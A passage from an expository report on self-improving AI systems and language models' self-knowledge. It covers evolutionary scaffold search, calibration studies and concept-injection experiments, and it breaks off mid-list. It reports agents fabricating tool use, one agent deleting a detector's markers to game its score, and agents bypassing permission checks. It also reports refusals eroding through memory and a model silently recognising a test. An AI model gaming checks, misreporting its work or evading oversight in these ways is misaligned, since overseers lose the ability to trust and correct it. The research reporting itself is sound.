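The rule came from training on 57 Atari games. It outperformed the leading hand-designed rules on those games and on ProcGen, a set of games not used to discover it. A second version, discovered on a larger and more varied collection of environments, did better still on unfamiliar tasks. This is one of the clearest cases in this area of an improved way of learning that works beyond the tasks that produced it.

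The discovered rule trains agents that play games but do not search for learning rules, so the method is not recursive. The outer process that found the rule stayed as people had designed it.

### The machinery of training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves programs whose quality a computer can measure. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and an evolutionary algorithm selects which versions to develop further. Gemini models have helped speed up the training of their successors in this way. The Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI teach itself?"), reports that AlphaEvolve made a matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened the training run by about 1%.

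Those two figures also show that one such gain can compound only a little. If a 23% speed-up saves 1% of total training time, the routine took up only about a twentieth of that time. Even reducing the routine's running time to zero would save only that twentieth, so further progress would require finding other slow components. Faster training leads to a system that is better at making such improvements only if the developers use the saved time to train a better model.

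### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Retraining a large model is expensive, so much of the work on self-modification changes the scaffold instead of the weights. Another advantage is that changing a scaffold is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding might also get better at changing itself.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine on this idea. It began with one simple coding agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a command line and a tool for editing whole files. It then produced one new agent in each of 80 rounds.

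1. It selects a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the logs of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the child still works and can edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

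An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n}$$

and its chance of selection is proportional to w. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that have had few children. An agent that solves 20% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.047. That is almost the same as the 0.050 of an agent that solves 50% and has nine. Weak agents therefore keep a real chance of becoming parents, and the ancestors of the final winner included two that had scored worse than their own parents.

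The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software issues, and from 14% to 38% on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. These figures come from subsets of tasks that the system also used to choose its agents, which tends to inflate the best agent's score. On the whole of Polyglot, the score rose less, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The changes were ones a human engineer might make. The agent learned to view part of a file and to replace a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file. It also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best one.

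To see which parts of the design mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the second row, the original agent made all the changes. Progress slowed early, and the final score was about 10 points lower than the full system's. Only 32.5% of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because three repeats of the full system on Polyglot differed by much less than 10 points. The agents in the full system therefore seem to have become somewhat better at making improvements, although o1 and its instructions, which decided what to work on, never changed.

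The gains carried over unevenly to other models and benchmarks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the scaffold evolved on SWE-bench raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. It also doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot, to 28.9%. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot helped less, adding only about one point with either of two Claude models and raising the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 24.5%. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

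### Selecting and rewriting the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses an agent's coding score as a sign of how good the agent will be at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) checked this by comparing each agent's score with the best result among its descendants. The correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, so an agent's own score accounted for only about 8 to 15% of the variation in their best result.

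Their alternative judges an agent by its whole family, which they call a clade:

$$\text{clade score} = \frac{\text{tasks passed by the agent and all its descendants}}{\text{tasks attempted by the agent and all its descendants}}$$

This correlated much better with later success (0.78 and 0.63). Using it to choose parents gave a score of 56.7% on a 60-task test, two tasks more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 53.3%. The larger gain was in computing time, which was 517 processor-hours instead of 1,231.

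A longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks raised the score of an agent based on GPT-5-mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. The improved agent solved 40.1% of tasks from a related benchmark that the system had not used, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor and 39.6% for a leading human-built scaffold using the same model. The gains carried over when the researchers switched both scaffolds to the larger GPT-5, and the two were again within one task of each other.

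In both systems, people wrote the instructions that tell an agent how to look for its next change, and the agent cannot edit them. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the part that does the task and the part that improves it into a single program that can edit all of itself. This matters most outside coding, because an agent that gets better at reviewing papers, for example, does not necessarily get better at editing code.

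The researchers also ran the most direct test so far of whether an improver had improved. They took hyperagents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot, and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each improver and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grader. Starting from a score of zero, the original improver typically made no gain, while the evolved improvers reached 63% accuracy. Transferring only the evolved improver and starting from the original worker gave almost the same result (62%), whereas transferring only the evolved worker gave 10%.

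The evolved improvers had developed general methods, including recording how each version performed and keeping notes on what had gone wrong and what to try next. According to one note, the latest version was accepting 94% of papers because an earlier correction had gone too far.

The original worker scored zero because it did not produce answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from fixing that. When the researchers let the improvers keep changing over 200 rounds, those that started from scratch nearly caught up, reaching 61% compared with 64% for the transferred ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

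Weco, a start-up, reported a similar pattern in July 2026. In its AIDE² system, an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent that does machine-learning research. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, the system ran unattended for eight days and 100 rounds, rejected about 90% of its proposals, and kept seven versions, each better than the last. On three benchmarks it had not seen, the improved agent beat a version that Weco's engineers had tuned by hand for two years. Weco then gave the improved agent the outer role. It made progress faster than the original outer agent had, but its best result was no better. Weco claims that self-improvement has become more cost-effective than human engineering, but does not claim that the improved agent is better at improving agents.

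In both experiments, a better improver mainly saved time. For gains to compound, it would also have to reach results that the old improver could not. One plausible reason it didn't is that the scaffold changed while the model inside it stayed the same.

### Changing the evaluator as well

A fixed test can also hold a system back, because it stops distinguishing between agents once they all do well. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the evaluators evolve alongside the agents. The system divides its search into periods, and one evaluator scores all the work within each period. Meanwhile, challengers compete on a separate set of examples with known answers, and one replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on that set. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because old and new scores would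 not be comparable.

In a test on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, GPT-6 Astra ran at its low reasoning setting, and the search included a code reviewer that evolved with the coder. The resulting scaffold solved 82.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% for a scaffold evolved without the reviewer and 68.8% for the same model in a standard scaffold. At the high reasoning setting, the gain over the standard scaffold shrank from 13.3 points to 2.7, and the scaffold evolved without the reviewer did slightly worse than the standard one. Apparently, the model could also achieve much of the evolved scaffolds' benefit by reasoning for longer.

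| System | What changes | What checks it | Did the improver get better? | Did the gains carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Training notes and settings, then weights | Questions with known answers | Yes, for about two rounds | From single passages to 200 at once |
| Discovered learning rule | How agents learn from reward | Game scores | Not applicable, since the outer process was fixed | Yes, to unfamiliar games |
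| AlphaEvolve | Routines used in training | Measured speed | Not shown | Specific to each routine |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold code | Coding tests | Probably | Strongly in some cases, barely in others |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Scaffold code | Coding tests | Selected for, not tested separately | Yes, to new tasks and a larger model |
| Hyperagents | Scaffold code, including the improver | Tests and human decisions | Yes, in a direct test | Yes, to a new subject |
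| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Scaffold code and evaluators | Tests and evolving evaluators | Not tested separately | To higher reasoning settings, with smaller gains |
| AIDE² | A research agent's code | Private scores | Faster, but no better in the end | Yes, to three unseen benchmarks |

### Gaming the measure

EURISKO's credit-taking heuristic has modern counterparts. In a side experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its model from fabricating tool use. The model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool and reported the output when it had run nothing. The researchers scored each agent by how rarely their detector caught this. One agent soon reached a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on, although it had been instructed to leave them alone. Another line of agents actually reduced the fabrications and scored 1.67 out of 2.

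A system that keeps whatever scores best would have selected the first agent and passed its trick on to its descendants. This makes reward hacking more serious here than in a single training run. The researchers caught the cheating by reading the code, and they found it was more common when agents could see the checking functions.

Hiding the test from the agents is now a standard precaution. AIDE² hides the scores used to choose which versions to keep, and gives each version the same amount of computing so that none can gain an advantage by using more. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also hid their final test tasks, but they acknowledge that this does not stop an agent from gaming the scores used during the search.

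Evaluators that learn can also be fooled. In the Red Queen experiments, AI reviewers tended to be too lenient towards AI-written papers. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer that was equally strict with human and AI work.

### How safety behaviour wears away

An agent can also become less safe without gaming anything. In the 2025 paper *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao and colleagues studied agents that changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflows. One coding agent at first refused about 99% of requests for harmful code. After it had built up a memory of its past work, it refused only about 54%, although nobody had attacked it or altered its weights.

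The likely mechanism is selection. If the score rewards finished tasks, changes that make an agent more willing to finish them are kept, and nothing in the loop protects its willingness to refuse. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that both bypass a permission check. One forgets the episode, while the other saves the workaround as a reusable skill, earns high scores with it and uses it in later work. A model trained on that work may learn to do the same.

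They distinguish six ways in which safety can weaken over successive changes:

- The agent's priorities drift, for example from reliable work towards high scores.
- Later changes build on earlier mistakes and enlarge them.
- False or malicious information enters the agent's memory.
- A safeguard that used to work becomes unreliable while ability rises.
- The evaluator changes or has a bias, so the wrong changes survive.
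- Unsafe habits pass to successors or to other agents.

These failures can overlap, and the evidence for them is uneven. Many of the studies that Gong and colleagues draw on found a failure after a single round of training, which does not show that harm builds up over many rounds. Researchers would need to test the intermediate versions and trace where each change came from to show that. An archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's allows this tracing because it records every agent's parent and every edit. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in that archive, but they selected agents for coding ability and did not measure whether refusals or other safeguards survived.

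Gong and colleagues suggest making safety checks part of the selection, so that an unsafe change never enters the archive. This should help with known dangers, but it also turns the safety check into another score that an agent might learn to satisfy without being safe.

### The need for tests that people make

Every system in the table depends on a measure that people chose, and most of the successes are in coding, mathematics and games, where a computer can easily check the result. Elsewhere, these systems are limited by the same gap between generating and verifying that limits self-play. Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, called verification "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems" in an interview for Schlak's (2026) *Der Spiegel* article, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* He added that people still decide which part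 of the code an AI should improve.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) conclude in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that no deployed system has convincingly improved its underlying capacity to improve. They suspect that this requires a threshold level of introspection, but the systems above have a more immediate limit. In the main experiments, even hyperagents, which can rewrite their whole program, cannot change how the surrounding process tests them or chooses parents for new versions. The researchers who built the hyperagents kept these parts fixed, partly for safety.

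The Red Queen Gödel Machine goes furthest towards replacing the human test, but it still needs one because its evaluators compete to match human decisions about papers and human grades for proofs. Paper writing has no benchmark, so the evolving reviewer supplies the only signal. A panel accepted 40.5% of the evolved writers' papers, compared with 21.8% of the baseline's, but the panel also consisted of AI reviewers.

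## What models know about themselves

Systems that rewrite themselves can rely on testing each change, but the old argument assumes a system that also knows its weaknesses and what is happening inside it. Researchers have looked for both kinds of self-knowledge in language models. Current models can predict to some extent which tasks they will complete, but they greatly overestimate how often they will succeed. They can describe some of their own habits. Some can also report that a researcher has tampered with their internal activity, though they often misidentify what was added.

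### Predicting success

A set of predictions is calibrated if events that get a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. For a model that attaches a probability $\hat{p}$ to each of its answers, this means

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer. These estimates were informative, but they were poorly calibrated on kinds of questions the training had not covered.

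Calibration alone does not make predictions useful. An agent that solves 35 of 100 tasks and predicts 35% for every one is perfectly calibrated, yet its predictions don't help anyone decide which tasks to give it. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, usually with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5, and ranking every success above every failure scores 1.

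*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extended the question from single answers to long coding tasks. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, either from the task and existing code alone or after reading the finished patch.

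| Model | Actual success | Predicted after reading the patch | AUROC before the work | AUROC after reading the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The models predicted between two and three and a half times as many successes as they achieved. Reading the patch seemed to make them slightly worse at telling successes from failures, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure. For a task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the estimated chance of success was 45% beforehand, because the agent would need to know an exact name used inside another program. After reading a plausible patch, a second copy of the model raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

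Checks during the work did not help much either. Claude's average estimate of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on tasks that failed. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered overconfidence by up to 15 points. However, GPT's estimates fell about equally for good and bad patches, so simply rescaling the original estimates would have worked better.

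Newer models also tend to be overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success before starting command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. The models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

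Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, measured what such errors cost. They offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. A model that succeeds with probability p can expect to earn

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot (-1) = 2p - 1$$

so it should accept only when p is above one half. The researchers chose contracts that the model could fulfil half the time, which means that accepting all of them would earn nothing on average. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. After several contracts with known outcomes, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the offers and made a profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

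Sonnet 3.5 had become more cautious about all the contracts without getting better at telling which ones it could fulfil. The added caution is a useful correction, but it would not help a learner find its particular weaknesses.

A model's ability to distinguish tasks it will complete from tasks it will fail would not prove much self-knowledge. The model may only be judging how hard the tasks are for anyone, as an experienced programmer can do by reading a bug report. To show that a model has knowledge specific to itself, researchers have to compare its predictions with those of an equally well-informed outsider.

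### Describing learned habits

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour without describing it in words. Some models learned to prefer risky economic options, and others learned to write insecure code. When asked, the models could describe these tendencies. For example, a model trained on insecure code would state that its code was insecure. Some models could also indicate that they had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, but by default they could not name the trigger.

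The models could describe their behaviour without seeing examples of it during the questioning, so they were not simply reading their own output. A simpler explanation than self-examination is that training on risky choices may shift the network towards risk in general, and that one shift could change both what the model chooses and how it describes itself. Later work by Bozoukov and colleagues fits this explanation. It found that a single pattern of internal activity, specific to the habit, can capture the effect, according to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026). If this explanation is right, the self-descriptions would still be accurate and useful, but a model might not notice habits that come without such a shift.

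In 2024, Binder and colleagues introduced a test that compares a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of another model. They trained one model, M1, to answer questions about what it would do in hypothetical situations, such as whether its reply would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model, M2, on records of M1's actual behaviour. If those records contained everything M1 knew about itself, M2 should have predicted M1's behaviour as well as M1 did, but M1's predictions were more accurate. They also remained accurate after the researchers changed M1's behaviour with further training, which suggests that M1 was not relying on a fixed description of itself.

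This advantage over outsiders is called privileged access. The researchers could produce it on simple tasks but not on more complex ones or in situations unlike those in training. They also noted that M1 might be simulating itself, in effect working out its reply to the hypothetical question and then reporting a property of that reply. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept this as privileged access but not as introspection in a strong sense. They say strong introspection also requires "second-order" processing, in which the network represents something about its own representations instead of merely using them.

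Other groups have had mixed results. Song and colleagues compared what open models said about grammar and likely next words with the probabilities that the same models assigned to sentences. If the models could introspect, each model's statements should have matched its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, but the researchers found no such advantage. Lederman and Mahowald point out that some of the models that failed were small. Song and colleagues later proposed counting a self-report as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could infer with the same amount of computing. Some apparent successes failed this stricter test.

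Plunkett and colleagues found stronger evidence that models can learn to report facts about themselves. They trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different factors, for instance how much price should matter compared with size. The models could then report those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have worked them out from the question. But the experiment does not show whether the models were observing their decisions as they made them or recalling facts stored during training.

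### Concept injection

The most direct experiments change a model's inner state and test whether the model detects the change. Lindsey developed this method, called concept injection, at Anthropic (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026).

While a model processes text, each layer of its network holds a long list of numbers, known as its activations. To find the pattern for a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for requests about other words. In a new conversation, he added the resulting vector $v$ to the activations $h$ of one layer:

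$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength of the injection. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject a thought, then asked the model whether it detected one and what it was about. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection and identified the concept correctly. The report also had to come before any mention of the concept, because otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from the odd word in its own output.

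Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, neither gave a false alarm. The actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is far below the 20% success rate.

Lindsey tested two simpler explanations. The first was that the injection might have made the model answer yes to any question. He injected concepts before unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model gave no more wrong answers than usual. The second was that injecting a concept such as bread might have made the model more likely to talk about bread, and answering yes was the easiest way to bring it up. He therefore invited the model to discuss any concept it chose if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

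Failures were much more common than successes. After an injection of "ocean", the model in one trial denied any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Strong injections made the model produce garbled text or left it able to talk only about the concept. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

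In a separate experiment that came closer to ordinary use, Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and the model described the word as an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity from before the word, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. Its answer evidently depended on its earlier internal activity as well as on the text. The model might have been checking its past intentions, or the injected pattern might have made the word seem to fit.

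#### Replications and the "apple" problem

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the most responsive layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent replies and Llama in 32%. Neither gave a false alarm, though there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The models were much worse at naming the concept, with rates of at most 14% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. These naming rates are the ones to compare with Claude's 20%, because Lindsey required a correct name.

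Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and in three quarters of those cases it guessed "apple". Its wrong guesses were common, concrete words whatever the researchers had injected. If the model had partial access to the injected thought, its errors should have resembled that thought, such as "cake" for "bread". Correct naming also dropped sharply when the injection stopped before the model began its reply. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and that they name the right concept mainly because the continuing injection makes them more likely to say the word.

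The controls also show that the effect is fragile. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model, which it had no way of detecting, as in itself. Even at one of the better settings, it reported feeling that it had hands in 29% of trials. At the better settings, though, it reported injected thoughts more often than it made these false claims, so it seems to detect some injections.

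#### Whether detection is introspection

Singh and colleagues question what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's design, the model's state is abnormal only in the trials with an injection, so a model that can recognise only that something is odd would score the same as one that can recognise interference with its activations.

Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result in the original test, but they often classified these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers added a third answer option for manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no manipulation. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original result and failed the new test. The researchers could not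 run the experiment on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outsiders cannot access their activations.

Singh and colleagues found a more basic problem in another kind of test, which did not require the model to have any access to its inner states. Researchers had labelled sentences according to a model's internal activity and shown that the model could learn to predict the labels. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words predicted the labels at least as accurately. When Singh and colleagues trained the measure of internal activity on randomly shuffled labels, so that it no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label.

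Concept injection does require such access. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the detection of injected concepts in Gemma 3 27B to two groups of internal features. The "gates" promote "no" as the default answer, while the "evidence carriers" respond to disturbances in many different directions and suppress the gates. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which is consistent with the "apple" result.

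The same research shows that this ability comes from training after pretraining. Before that later training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. In OLMo, another open model, the ability appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not after training only to imitate good answers. Training also hides some of the ability. When the researchers removed the internal direction that leads Gemma to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) offers a related explanation for low scores. In open models, the signal of an injection appears in the middle layers and weakens before the model answers.

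The circuit rules out the idea that injections only push the model towards "yes", but it does not answer Singh and colleagues' objection. Its evidence carriers respond to almost any disturbance, which is close to what Singh and colleagues mean by a general sensitivity to irregularity, and they got their result on the same Gemma model. If introspection means any self-knowledge that comes from internal access, some models have a little of it. But this knowledge seems limited to noticing that something is wrong, which would not tell a system what to repair.

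### Reading models with instruments

A system could also learn about its inner states from tools, much as a patient learns about a fracture from an X-ray. In 2025 Li and colleagues trained language models to explain their own computations, using the results of existing interpretability methods as the correct answers. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could explain some internal features they had not seen before. A model generally explained itself better than another model could, even when the other model was more capable. This is another sign of privileged access, although the explanations can be only as reliable as the methods that supplied the training answers.

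Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided the need for correct explanations. They used two copies of the model under study. The first turns the activations h into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training reduces the reconstruction error, which one can write as

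$$\left\| h - R(V(h)) \right\|^2$$

where V is the copy that writes and R is the copy that reconstructs. A description that leaves out important information should make the reconstruction worse.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code that uses innocent phrases to mean something else. In practice, the descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models, and the researchers checked important findings with other methods. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it.

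Other tools read out single concepts. The Jacobian lens estimates how activity in a middle layer would affect the model's later output and uses this to list the concepts present in that layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe preliminary work on an improved version, which groups similar activations and discards groups that give poor readings. It revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

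These tools have become more important because models write down less of their thinking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Fully explaining a network's mechanisms has proved difficult, and Lindsey's team at Anthropic has shifted towards methods that can help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Lindsey considers it tractable to translate a network's activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on this approach, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

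So far, mainly developers use these instruments. The readings become part of the system's self-knowledge only if the system receives them and can use them. Receiving them is technically easy, since an agent can run an interpretability program like any other code. It is harder to get readings that are accurate and complete enough to guide a change.

Models are further from knowing how they are built. Zhang and colleagues argue that lasting self-improvement requires introspection. They start from a theorem in computer science that a program can obtain and use a complete description of its own code, so self-reference is not a logical barrier. But a language model does not receive its own weights as input when it runs, and an agent that opened the file containing its weights would find billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret. Zhang and colleagues call what current models have "quasi-introspection".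 Their formal requirement for introspection applies only to a system that can modify all of itself.

### Whether self-knowledge is growing

Growth and acceleration are different claims. If three models released at equal intervals score $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ on the same test, growth requires the scores to rise. Acceleration requires

$$s_3 - s_2 > s_2 - s_1$$

and the difference between the two gains has to be larger than the measurement error. Two of the studies compare successive models, but neither estimates a rate.

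Barkan and colleagues tested Claude, GPT and Llama models on the same 1,140 short programming tasks. More capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident and appeared to be better at telling which tasks they would solve and which they would fail. The GPT and Llama families showed no such trend, but most Claude models still made this distinction less well than several GPT and Llama models. On longer tasks, models built to reason at length predicted their success no better than the others.

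The fall in overconfidence is limited evidence that models know themselves better, because overconfidence also falls when a model succeeds more often. If a model always predicts 90% success and its real success rate rises from 40% to 80%, its overconfidence drops from 50 points to 10 even though its predictions have not changed. Discrimination is a better guide because constant predictions always score 0.5, but it can also change with the mix of easy and hard tasks.

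Lindsey compared how well nine Claude models could report their inner states. The two newest and most capable, Opus 4 and 4.1, did best. Among the other seven, performance did not follow capability closely, and variants with different post-training gave quite different results. In the experiments on Gemma, removing a habit of refusal raised detection from 11% to 64%. A new model might therefore score much higher because its developers changed how it talks about itself, even if its access to its own states stayed the same.

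Both comparisons end with models from 2025, so they don't cover the current generation. Self-knowledge seems to have grown in one family of models, on some tests, but no measured rate supports calling the growth "accelerating".

Psychologists have a measure that would make a better comparison possible. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, describe the ratio

$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

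where d′ is a person's or model's sensitivity on the task itself and meta-d′ is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Dividing by d′ corrects for the advantage that a more able model would otherwise have. Researchers could apply this to successive models from one developer, with the same questions each time, and see whether self-knowledge rises faster than ability or merely along with it.

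## Whether self-knowledge makes a system learn faster

Self-knowledge can speed up learning only if it changes what a system does next, for example which exercises it picks or which part of its code it edits. The old argument assumes this effect. Few experiments have tested it, and many of those used small models. The results suggest that a learner benefits from accurate estimates of its own abilities, but they do not show that it needs such estimates or must produce them itself.

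### Why self-knowledge should help

Liu and van der Schaar divide metacognition in learning into knowledge, planning and evaluation. An agent's metacognitive knowledge covers what it can do, what a task demands and which ways of learning work. Planning means using this knowledge to decide what to learn and how. Evaluation means tracking progress and judging the plan. For example, an agent might find that keeping notes has helped it more than retraining. Liu and van der Schaar call metacognition intrinsic if the agent makes these decisions while it learns, and extrinsic if people have made them in advance.

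They argue that an extrinsic loop can fail when the tasks change. For instance, retraining on one's own correct answers suits reasoning problems but may do little for fine motor skills. The loop can also fail when the agent changes. An athlete's early progress may come from simple corrections, while later progress needs subtler ones. Similarly, a loop in which a model filters its own answers loses its effect once the model gets better at solving problems than at checking them.

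Liu and van der Schaar's most encouraging example is Voyager, a Minecraft agent that did better choosing its own tasks than following a curriculum designed by experts. This comparison doesn't isolate self-knowledge, though, since GPT-4's knowledge of Minecraft could also have improved Voyager's choices. Liu and van der Schaar accept that their claim still needs systematic tests. They also don't recommend full autonomy, because an agent left to itself might get stuck in a loop that teaches it nothing. They would rather have people and agents share the work. For example, people could set goals and limits, and the agent could manage its learning within them.

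Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, where he set out his idea of seed AI, described four stages in a program's understanding of its own code:

1. The program can rewrite code without changing the method that the code carries out, as a compiler does when it makes software run faster.
2. It can swap one method for another that serves the same purpose. It would recognise, for example, that two ways of storing a list do the same job.
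3. It can connect particular algorithms to simple measures of their usefulness, such as how quickly they retrieve a concept. This allows it to invent and test new algorithms.
4. It can trace how its code produces its thinking and how its thinking produces intelligence, so it can add a process that contributes to intelligence in a new way.

He contrasted such a program with evolution, which has no foresight and so rarely finds two changes that are harmful separately but useful together. A designer who understands the parts can make both changes at once. With 1,000 possible edits there are 499,500 possible pairs, so a blind search may need about 500 times as many tests to find a useful pair as to find a useful single edit.

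Yudkowsky placed the second stage beyond the AI of 2002. Coding agents now routinely make second-stage changes, and agents that invent and test new tools for their own scaffolds come close to the third stage. Unlike scaffolds, however, the weights that determine most of what an agent can do are not code that people can read. Yudkowsky also warned that a program able to invent algorithms would not necessarily invent better ones than its programmers.

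### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that a system cannot keep improving itself without introspection. They start from a puzzle the mathematician John von Neumann worked on in the late 1940s. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, whereas living things have offspring as complex as they are, and over generations sometimes more complex. Von Neumann concluded that there is a critical level of complexity and linked it to a system's ability to copy itself completely.

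John von Neumann's self-copying machine has a constructor that builds whatever a description specifies, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller that operates both. It also carries a description of these three parts. The controller has the copier duplicate the description, has the constructor build a new machine from one copy, and then attaches the other copy to the new machine. Because the copier duplicates the description without interpreting it, the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain another, and so on forever.

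A piece of text can work in the same way. Anyone who carries out this instruction ends up with the instruction itself:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

The words outside the quotation marks are the active part, and the words inside are the description. Programs that print their own code use the same trick.

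The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general theorem about such programs in 1938. Take any procedure f that turns one program text into another and always finishes. There is then a program e for which

$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}$$

where φ_e stands for what program e computes, and the symbol ≃ means that the two programs behave identically on every input. In practice, this means a programmer can write a program as though it had a copy of its own text, and the theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

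Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that modifies itself in four steps.

1. It recovers its own complete text, e.
2. It simulates itself for at most T steps. Without this limit, the simulation might never end.
3. An evaluator, V, scores the simulated run.
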